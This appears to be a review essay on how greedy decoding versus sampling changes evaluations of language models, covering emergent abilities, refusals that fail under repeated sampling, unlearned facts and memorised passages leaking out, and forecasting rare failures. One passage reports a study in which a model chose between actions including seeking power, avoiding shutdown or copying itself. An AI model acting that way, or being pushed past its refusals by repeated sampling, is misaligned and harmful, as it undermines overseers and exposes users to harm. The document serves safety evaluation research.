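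Larger models showed a similar split. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The near-zero group had failed to learn the answer format, so much of this jump reflects the ability to give a valid letter rather than knowledge of the subjects. With 10% MMLU, all 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or higher.

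In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment in training when such a change happens. They used checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. They counted the ability as present when the right token was the most likely one, which is a greedy test.

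Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In the run examined in detail, the right token's probability stayed very small for a long time, then rose abruptly between two saved versions, which were usually 1,000 training steps apart. Before that point, sampling would rarely have produced the right token either, so greedy decoding wasn't hiding the ability.

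The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. They also trained a one-layer model to compute each output bit from three of 16 input bits. Its loss fell in sudden steps as it learned parts of the rule, but when they steered its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

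These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the experiments track simple skills. The experiments show that a model's probabilities can change suddenly, and neither the decoding policy nor a pass mark can have caused that change. They don't show how many of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed arose this way.

### Separating policy, metric and model

The decoding policy can change the model size at which an ability seems to appear. Suppose three successively larger models are right in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of samples. Their chances of getting at least one right answer in 16 samples are about 2%, 15% and 81%, so the third model seems to have the ability. An evaluator who looks at one greedy answer may not find it until a later model. On tasks with long answers and several routes to the right result, greedy decoding and sampling can give different results at every model size. The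 claim by Joshi and colleagues is most plausible for these tasks.

If a jump in accuracy at some model size disappears when the evaluator gives partial credit or records the probability of the right answer, the metric caused the jump. If that probability also jumps, the cause is in the model, and the evaluator needs several training runs to tell whether the jump comes from the model's size or from chance in one run.

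A direct test of the claim would therefore need many sizes from one family, several training runs at each size, and greedy and single-sample answers to the same questions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues cover the sizes and training runs but don't compare decoding policies. Joshi and colleagues compare the policies, but at no more than three sizes per family in their classification experiments. Their evidence doesn't establish that emergent abilities disappear under greedy decoding, and for short answers greedy scoring is more likely to make a gradual improvement look sudden.

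## Whether tests with greedy decoding miss rare harmful behaviour

A harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 samples matters more than an equally rare right answer. The right answer is of little use to someone who reads a single reply, but a service that handles a million requests with that rate of harm will give about 1,000 harmful replies, even if no evaluator saw one during testing.

Joshi and colleagues argue that greedy tests systematically underestimate tail behaviour, which a model shows in only a small share of samples. Their comparison of attack success across models uses simulations, so evidence about real models has to come from other studies.

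### What a clean test can rule out

If each sample is harmful with probability q, the chance that at least one of k samples is harmful is 1 − (1 − q)^k, the k-sample formula introduced earlier. With q = 0.01, an evaluator who draws 16 samples will see no harmful answers 85% of the time, and would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The same formula limits what an evaluator can conclude from a test without failures. If the harmful rate is q, then n samples are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

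$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean samples, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000, that it is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses a more general version of this bound that also covers tests with some failures. For example, one failure in 100 samples gives an upper limit of about 4.7%.

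A greedy answer provides no such bound because it isn't a random draw. It can differ from most samples, as in the earlier arithmetic example. A greedy test can therefore understate the risk, when the greedy answer is harmless but most samples are harmful, or overstate it in the reverse case.

Testing many prompts doesn't remove the difference between greedy decoding and sampling. An evaluator who samples one answer to each of 1,000 random prompts learns little about any single prompt but gets an unbiased estimate of the average rate of harmful answers. An evaluator who takes the greedy answer to each prompt estimates the share of prompts whose greedy answer is harmful. Only measurement can show how much these two quantities differ.

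### Refusals under repeated sampling

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. About half the prompts called for a refusal and the rest for an answer. Each model responded to every prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times at each of three temperatures. Three classifiers decided by majority vote which responses were refusals.

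When the greedy answer was a refusal, an average of 96.8% of the samples at T = 1 were also refusals. The average fell to 91.9% at T = 2, which is an unusually high temperature and further from ordinary use. With its default settings, Llama-3.1-8B produced broken text in 99.97% of answers at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues gave it a different rule for cutting off unlikely tokens.

When greedy decoding produces a refusal, a single sample is therefore usually a refusal too, but drawing ten samples reveals more exceptions. The table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer other than a refusal.

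| Model | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% |

These exceptions are concentrated on a few prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B at T = 1, about 5.5% of samples failed to repeat the refusal. If every prompt had that rate, the k-sample formula predicts that 43% of prompts would show at least one failure in ten samples, but only 17% did. Prompts with at least one failure had roughly three in ten on average, so greedy decoding hid a common behaviour on those prompts.

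Not every exception was harmful, because some of the refused prompts were innocent and a model can respond to a dangerous request without giving dangerous help. Of the 1,107 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused with greedy decoding, 1,019 warranted a refusal. For these prompts, 4.3% of samples at T = 1 were coherent answers other than refusals.

Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts for which the greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful. At T = 2, the panel labelled between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples as harmful, depending on the model. Rates this low are hard to tell apart from classifier errors. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the panel's refusal labels, but none of its harm labels. They agreed with all 25 non-refusals, which by the 3/n rule only limits the error rate for non-refusal labels to about 12%.

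Safety benchmarks typically test each request once, according to Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, who examined how much the result depends on the draw. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label often changed between seeds:

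| Model | Requests with a changed label, T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so the changes at T = 0 need another explanation. One is rounding on the server, since Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests. Another is the judge, which ran with sampling and gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's five texts were identical. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81 changes that Larsen recorded for Qwen 2.5 at T = 0.

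For Llama, one greedy answer matched the majority label of five greedy runs on 98.7% of requests, while one sample at T = 1 matched the majority label of five samples on 90.3%. Larsen therefore recommends one run per request for greedy tests and more at higher temperatures. But the 98.7% figure only compares greedy runs with each other, so it doesn't show that a greedy answer predicts the model's sampled answers. Majority labels can also hide rare harm, because a request that produces one harmful answer in five still counts as refused.

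Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 80% of its responses had the same label. Instability was most common where the right response is debatable. The unstable share was 89% for requests about copyrighted material, 22% for those about hacking and zero for the 15 about self-harm.

In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once in 20 responses. For the typical combination in this group, Larsen expects the first compliance after two attempts. The estimate leaves out combinations where the model never complied in 20 responses, but that result is compatible with a compliance rate of up to about 14%.

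The two studies don't agree on whether sampling makes models less safe on average. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at T = 1, and suspects that the answers had become less coherent. Howard and colleagues compared sampled and greedy refusal rates on prompts that called for a refusal, across 21 combinations of model and test set. At T = 2, the sampled rate was lower in 18 combinations and higher in two, but they counted incoherent text as a failure to refuse. A greedy test may therefore give an average that is roughly right, too high or too low, and it can't identify the prompts on which a refusal depends on which tokens are sampled.

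### Facts that return after unlearning

Developers sometimes train a model to forget facts it has learned, such as private information. Researchers call this unlearning, and they usually check the result with greedy decoding.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the facts were gone, but sampled answers still contained some of them. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. If every question had the same number of samples, each of these questions must have had at least one leak, so the high limits aren't due to small samples alone. This is because a question with no leaks gets the lowest possible limit, which must be 10% or less since the other 62% of questions had limits in that range.

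They also sampled 1,024 answers to a question about an invented author from models trained with different unlearning methods. Methods with the same greedy score could have very different distributions. In a wider comparison, however, the average sample score matched the greedy score for two of the methods, so for those two the greedy test missed only the variation.

Sampling can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that at least one of k samples reveals a fact the model should have forgotten. They trained a small Llama model on facts about invented authors, applied several unlearning methods and sampled at T = 1 without a top-p cut-off. They also tested a model that was not trained on the facts to be forgotten.

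| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never saw the facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The second row is a baseline for the others. That model never saw the facts, so it couldn't leak them, yet it was scored as revealing 62.2% of them within 128 samples. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, for example about an author's field of study, and others may be errors by the program that compared the answers. For NPO, only the 12 points above this baseline are evidence of remaining knowledge. BLUR-NPO scored below the baseline throughout, so its rise from 10.9% to 55.2% doesn't show that it remembers anything.

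RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the answers that leak to the material the model should forget. Its score is far below chance, which suggests that it suppresses the right answer instead of returning the model to the state it was in before it learned the answer. That may be good enough for someone who wants a fact kept private.

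Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain how greedy decoding can miss a leak. In their example, the first token of the sensitive answer is unlikely, but once the sampler picks it, the model assigns high probability to the rest. Greedy decoding never picks that first token, so it never produces the rest of the answer.

The sampling settings strongly affected leakage. With top-p sampling at p = 0.2, leakage hardly rose with more samples, even at T = 1. This setting keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 0.2, so the output is close to that of greedy decoding. Without a cut-off, leakage rose with more samples even at T = 0.2. An evaluator who samples with a strict cut-off can therefore miss much the same leaks as one who uses greedy decoding.

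Scholten and colleagues propose reducing the variation by training the model to be more certain of its answers to questions about the forgotten material, and switching to greedy decoding when it is confident. In their tests, this greatly reduced leakage and kept the model's other answers varied. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that unlearning should stop the model from producing sensitive tokens without making it more deterministic. In their tests, NPO with the added training for certainty leaked slightly more than NPO alone (76.4% against 74.5% at 128 samples).

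### Memorised passages

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word. The usual test gives a model the beginning of a passage and checks whether the greedy continuation matches the rest. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that the reports accompanying Gemini and Llama models relied on this test.

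Hayes and colleagues instead calculate the probability that a sampled continuation matches exactly, without drawing any samples. They run the whole passage through the model once, record each token's probability under the chosen sampling settings, and multiply these probabilities. The k-sample formula then gives the chance that the passage appears within k attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that fill in tokens step by step, not always from left to right.

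In one example, the right token ranked first at every position in the continuation except one, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and didn't return to the passage. A random sample had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole continuation, so 17 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether models would reproduce 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails, prompting with the first 50 tokens of each passage and checking for the next 50. Pythia 2.8B, an open model, reproduced 1.3% of the passages with greedy decoding and could eventually reproduce 9.04% with sampling. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Reaching the sampling figures takes an enormous number of samples, so they show what a very persistent user could extract.

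The greedy test overstates the risk that someone who makes only a few attempts will get the model to reproduce a passage. Greedy decoding reproduces a passage whenever the right token ranks first at every position, even if the passage as a whole is improbable. If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always reproduces it, but a plain sample does so only about 0.5% of the time. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of passages, and it took more than 17 samples before the same share had at least an even chance of appearing.

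Greedy decoding can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate under sampling at every number of attempts. By contrast, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that unlearning methods nearly always kept the same ranking under sampling as under greedy decoding. The reliability of a greedy comparison therefore depends on the models and the task.

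Lucky guesses are a much smaller problem here than in unlearning, because a model is very unlikely to produce the right 50 tokens by chance. To check this, Hayes and colleagues repeated the calculation with emails that the model had not seen in training. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training passages.

Greedy decoding can reveal strong memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could deterministically produce nearly the whole book. A greedy test is therefore most likely to miss text that the model has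 memorised only partly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Even a test with thousands of prompts covers a tiny fraction of what a popular service will receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

For each test prompt, they estimate q, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most values are far too small to produce a failure during the test, but they vary between prompts, and the highest ones follow a pattern. Let Q(n) be the value of q that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for large n

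$$-\log\bigl(-\log Q(n)\bigr) = c\,\log n + d$$

for some constants c and d. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and according to the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a probability above 1.7%. An evaluator who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

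The researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest rate of harmful responses to any one prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low only 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A single forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

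Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce harmful answers more than 50% of the time.

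The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

### A product that uses greedy decoding

A company could reply that its product uses greedy decoding, so it has no risk of sampling a rare harmful response. This is correct for a fixed prompt, and it is a safety advantage of determinism. If the arithmetic is repeatable, a user who resends a refused prompt gets the same refusal every time, so 16 attempts are no more dangerous than one.

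Howard and colleagues propose the less drastic option of using greedy decoding only for refusals. Their system starts each answer with greedy decoding and checks whether the opening matches a known form of refusal. If it does, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the system discards the text and samples a new answer. Among prompts refused under greedy decoding, the share with at least one non-refusal in ten samples at T = 1 fell from 3.2–17.2% to 1.3–9.6%, depending on the model. The typical delay rose by only 2 to 4%. The system gives no protection when the greedy answer is harmful.

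In a product that uses only greedy decoding, harmful behaviour is rare when few prompts produce it. If the greedy answer is harmful for a share h of users' prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer among N randomly drawn prompts is 1 − (1 − h)^N. With h = 0.0001 and N = 100,000, at least one harmful answer is practically certain. Paraphrases count as separate prompts, since the model may refuse one wording and answer another.

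A greedy test is the right test for such a product, and the evaluator should use the whole budget on different prompts. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts all get clean greedy answers, the 3/n rule limits h to about 0.03%. Drawing 16 samples for each of 625 prompts takes the same number of answers, but even if all of them are clean, 625 prompts can only limit the share of bad prompts to about 0.5%.

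Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism also makes an exploit reliable once someone has found it. If a service that samples gives a harmful answer to a prompt 20% of the time, a service that uses greedy decoding gives one either every time or never.

The model's probabilities remain useful for evaluating a product that uses greedy decoding, because they show how close a prompt is to failing. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular role, such as a medical or sales assistant. Greedy decoding picks the bad action when its probability exceeds 0.5.

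They used only test sets in which no system prompt reached that threshold, so a greedy test would have found no failures and given no indication of how many to expect in a larger set. They used these probabilities, all below 0.5, to forecast how many system prompts in the larger set would reach the threshold. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

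These were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour in open conversation. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to make a model fail adapt their prompts to its answers, so neither the forecasts nor the 3/n rule applies to those prompts.

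## Whether a model's output is best described as a distribution

Jones and colleagues used the probabilities of bad actions that greedy decoding never chose to forecast failures on other prompts. They treated each probability as a fact about the model, although no output showed it. Researchers disagree about what kind of fact this is. Some describe a language model as a distribution over texts, and others as a fixed function, one part of a system that includes the decoding policy, or something with dispositions.

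### A distribution or a function

Joshi and colleagues conclude that treating a language model as a deterministic program is "a category error", a mistake about what kind of thing it is. In their view, a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to all possible texts, and no single text represents it. The best argument for describing a model's output as a distribution is that many facts about models, such as that one answers "autumn" in 30% of samples, can't be stated otherwise.

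*On the attribution of confidence* (2024) instead defines language models as functions that take a sequence of tokens and return a probability for each possible next token. One reason to favour this definition is that nothing in the network is random. With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, the same prompt always produces the same probabilities, and the sampler makes the random draw afterwards. Similarly, an insurer's mortality table consists of probabilities but is not itself random.

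Joshi and colleagues seem to contradict themselves here. In their abstract they deny that language models are "fixed functions", but a few pages later they write that a model implements a fixed function from an input text to a distribution over outputs. Both statements can be true, because they concern different functions:

$$f:\ \text{prompt} \to \text{text} \qquad\qquad F:\ \text{prompt} \to \text{distribution over texts}$$

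They reject f and accept F, so the distribution and the function are two descriptions of the same mathematics.

A disagreement remains over their further claim that a model is "fundamentally stochastic". Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism comes from the decoding code and not from the model, but the same is true of randomness. The network computes 0.30 for "autumn" whether the code then draws a token or takes the likeliest one. Even a sampled answer comes from an ordinary program if the seed counts as part of the input. Let G(x, u) be the text that the program writes for prompt x and seed u. Then

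$$p(y \mid x) \approx \text{share of seeds } u \text{ for which } G(x,u) = y$$

Calling G a program is therefore no category error. The mistake would be to take one of its outputs for all of them.

Next-token probabilities define a distribution over finite texts only if generation ends with probability 1. Suppose the end marker has a probability of 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance that the text never ends is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2, so the probabilities of all finite texts add up to only 1/2. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) mentions this exception and cites research showing that common language models avoid it.

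### The model together with its decoding policy

A network needs a decoding policy to produce text, so one can argue that behaviour belongs to the two together. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, similarly define a "simulator" as a base model combined with sampling and a user interface. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat whether anything inside represents the world as mainly a question about the model, but attribute dispositions to act mainly to the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it.

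The measurements support describing a model's output as a distribution. Phi-4's accuracy on nested expressions fell by more than half when sampling at temperature 1 replaced greedy decoding, so its accuracy on the task is defined only for a given decoding policy.

Joshi and colleagues adopt the same view when they describe emergent abilities as properties of a model and a decoder together. This view is hard to reconcile with their claim that greedy decoding hides abilities. If an ability belongs to the pair, a model that always fails under greedy decoding has no hidden ability in that system. The same weights with a vote over nine samples form a different system, which does have the ability. For greedy decoding to hide something, that thing must be a property of the weights alone, such as the distribution. An evaluator should study the pair to predict what a product will do, but needs the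 distribution to find out what people could get out of published weights.

### Dispositions and propensities

A disposition is a property that shows itself under particular conditions. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) repeats the usual example of a fragile glass, which breaks when struck but is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples is disposed to give harmful answers even during a test in which none appear.

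Philosophers debating whether language models have beliefs and desires have appealed to dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper argues that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers.

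Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because a small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute a stable goal to the model. In reply, they suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different texts. Sampling adds to the difficulty, because if a model chooses one plan in 55% of samples and an incompatible plan in 45%, it is unclear which it desires. Greedy decoding would produce the first plan every time, but that consistency would be poor evidence of a firm desire because it would come from the decoding policy.

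People who evaluate AI systems use "propensity" more broadly. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. It proposes using different system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, and estimating its position from its responses. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than capabilities alone. A propensity in this sense summarises behaviour across many tasks, whereas a next-token probability concerns a single step.

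In the philosophy of probability, a propensity is a physical tendency that produces chances, as the uneven weight of a loaded die does. In *The Chances of Propensities*, Suárez separates the propensity from the chances it produces and argues that each probability function should carry an index. Suárez isn't writing about language models, but the distinction suits them. The model's weights would be the lasting property, and each combination of system prompt, temperature and top-p would give its own distribution, indexed by those settings.

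Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interpretations of "probability"*, rejects propensities in deterministic cases because the uncertainty is in the observer's mind, not in the object. A seeded sampler is such a case. If a network assigns "autumn" a probability of 0.30 and seed 42 leads to "autumn", it does so every time, and an observer who knows this should not put the chance at 30%. But the 0.30 also describes the program, because the network computes it and it determines what share of seeds lead to "autumn". An observer who didn't know the seed and put the chance at 50% would be wrong about the program.

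### Which distribution

The same weights produce many distributions. The system prompt changes the probabilities because it is part of the text the model continues, and the sampling settings change them again before a token is drawn. Anyone who refers to "the model's distribution" therefore needs a reason to prefer certain settings.

For a model that has only gone through pretraining, there is a good reason to prefer temperature 1 without a cut-off. Pretraining minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose writers continue the season prompt with "spring", "autumn", "summer" and "winter" in 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of cases, and the model has learned these frequencies exactly. Each policy then has the following average loss on the writers' choices:

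| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1.14 |
| T = 2 | 1.19 |
| T = 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Greedy | infinite |

If q stands for the writers' frequencies and p for any other set of probabilities, then

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) \;\ge\; -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$$

with equality only when p and q are the same. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text, and temperature 1 leaves the result unchanged. Greedy decoding has an infinite loss because it gives "autumn" no probability at all, although writers often choose it.

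The frequencies a language model learns are frequencies in text, which can differ from frequencies in the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. They also use a biased coin to show that people may want three different distributions from a model. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants natural text about a toss wants "heads" as often as writers would put it, which may be more than 60%. Someone who wants the best guess should get "heads" every time, because guessing "heads" only 60% of the time would be right less often. Someone who wants the coin's probability needs the number itself, and Wagner and Abend argue that the sound way to get it, unless developers train a separate estimator, is to have the model write it out.

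A greedy answer can state that a coin has a 60% probability of landing heads, which weakens the objection that determinism prevents a model from expressing uncertainty. Greedy decoding omits only the uncertainty that would appear as variation between sampled answers, and some of that variation may reflect writers' habits. The accuracy of these stated percentages has to be measured.

Post-training weakens the case for temperature 1. When a model learns to imitate example answers, the target becomes the frequencies in a collection that people assembled to be helpful. Reinforcement learning removes the link to frequencies. It rewards single answers, so as Wagner and Abend point out, the model would earn the most by giving all its probability to the best-rewarded answer. Developers hold this back with a penalty for moving away from the earlier distribution. If p₀ is that earlier distribution,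 r(y) is the reward, and the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), the best possible result is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose "autumn" earns a reward of 1 and the other seasons earn nothing. Its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54 if β is 1, to 0.76 if β is 0.5, and to more than 0.999 if β is 0.1. The final probability depends heavily on β, which the developer chose, and it no longer estimates how often anything happens.

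If p₀ gives every option the same probability, changing the temperature has the same effect as changing the penalty's strength, β. Sampling at temperature T then gives each option a weight of $e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}$, so β = 0.5 with T = 1 produces the same distribution as β = 1 with T = 0.5. The remaining reason to prefer temperature 1 is practical. Google, for example, optimised the reasoning of its Gemini 3 models for that setting, so it is a sensible choice for describing what users of those models get.

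### Characters in superposition

Shanahan and colleagues describe such a distribution as one over characters. They discuss base models, before any reinforcement learning. A chatbot built on a base model plays a character sketched in the opening text, but it maintains a "superposition" of all the characters that fit the conversation so far rather than settling on one in advance. The word comes from quantum physics and here means a probability distribution. Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that the network stores the characters explicitly.

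One sampled sentence can change the mixture of characters a lot. Suppose a conversation fits a polite assistant with probability 0.95 and a hostile character with probability 0.05. If the assistant would insult the user 0.1% of the time and the hostile character 50% of the time, an insult appears in about 2.6% of samples. Once the insult is in the text, the probability of the hostile character rises from 0.05 to about 0.96, so the hostility will probably continue. Greedy decoding never produces the insult as long as a polite sentence remains the most likely.

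Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without choosing an object. Each answer rules out some objects, and if the user gives up, the chatbot names one that still fits. If the user then presses "regenerate", it will sometimes name a different one that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the questions create the object.

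The regenerate test doesn't work under greedy decoding. If the arithmetic is repeatable, the chatbot names the same object every time, as a player who had chosen one would. A user can still show that the chatbot hasn't chosen by continuing the same conversation in two ways. Suppose the remaining objects are a piano (0.40), a fridge (0.35) and an oven (0.25), and the chatbot's yes-or-no answers follow these probabilities. If the user asks for the object, the chatbot names the piano. If the user instead asks whether the object belongs in a kitchen, the chatbot answers yes, because the fridge and the oven have a combined probability of 0.60, whereas a player who had chosen the piano would answer no.

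A chatbot can commit to an object by writing it down in text that the user doesn't see, as Shanahan and colleagues note. A reasoning model could do this in its reasoning, provided the service keeps that reasoning for later turns. A single sample at the start would then fix the object for the whole game.

Shanahan and colleagues also reject the idea that a base model has a true character that a clever prompt can expose. A model trained on text full of villains can play a villain, but doing so does not reveal a secret agenda. On their account, the character that appears under greedy decoding is no more genuine than a rare one. Their argument is less convincing for assistants, because developers use post-training to make one character far more probable than the rest. The usual character is therefore a better description of the system, although a rare one can still do harm.

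### Rounding noise and open-ended behaviour

Joshi and colleagues regard rounding noise as a nuisance, but Karelin and colleagues value it because it stops anyone from repeating a run exactly. They compare this with "mortal computation", in which a program is so closely tied to its hardware that nobody can copy it, and it ends when the hardware fails.

They argue that a program anyone can restart has nothing at stake and so can't acquire values or meaning. They also argue that if the starting conditions and the rules fix every output, meaning can't affect any of them. An unrepeatable system might escape both problems and become open-ended, which means it keeps producing new and increasingly complex behaviour without limit.

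Karelin and colleagues accept that indeterminism alone isn't enough and propose a test. The system must produce meaningful output that adapts to its context, and the randomness must be essential to it. If removing the randomness wouldn't affect the system's behaviour, the randomness plays no constructive role.

Rounding noise in language models probably fails this test. Batch-invariant kernels remove it without making sampled answers any less varied. Karelin and colleagues could reply that removing the noise affects behaviour by making individual runs repeatable. But then any noise would pass the test, including noise that only makes a system worse.

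Novelty also doesn't seem to depend on whether a run can be repeated. Suppose two copies of a service each write the same new poem by sampling, and only one records its seed. An engineer can reproduce only that copy's run, but the poem is equally new in both cases.

Karelin and colleagues' other support is indirect. They note that indeterminism has coincided with recent gains in performance. Larger models run on more processors, often at lower precision, so size could explain both the indeterminism and the gains. They also cite simulations of artificial life in which random mutations produced new digital organisms. Those mutations were useful because selection kept the successful ones, and a model with fixed weights has no such process while it answers. They suggest that prompts could be copied and mutated instead. That might work, but a seeded random generator could supply the mutations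 just as well.

### The comparison with noise in human thought

Joshi and colleagues call variability the heart of "artificial cognition". *Noise in Cognition* reviews the evidence that human judgement is noisy too. When people choose twice between the same two gambles of similar value, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time. Even after researchers allow for a gradual shift towards safer options, more than 14% of repeated choices remain inconsistent.

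The review separates noise in the senses, in thinking, and in the response. In one experiment, participants combined several visual clues. Noise in combining the clues explained almost all the deviations from ideal reasoning, and repeated trials showed that about two thirds of this noise was random rather than the result of a consistently wrong method.

Noise enters a language model at different points than it enters human thought. The network receives exact tokens, so it has nothing like sensory noise. Rounding affects the computation, but usually only slightly. Sampling happens after the network has computed the probabilities, so it is most like noise in a person's response. However, each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next step, so over a long chain of reasoning, sampling also affects the computation. The comparison with human thought is therefore more plausible for long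 reasoning than for a one-token answer.

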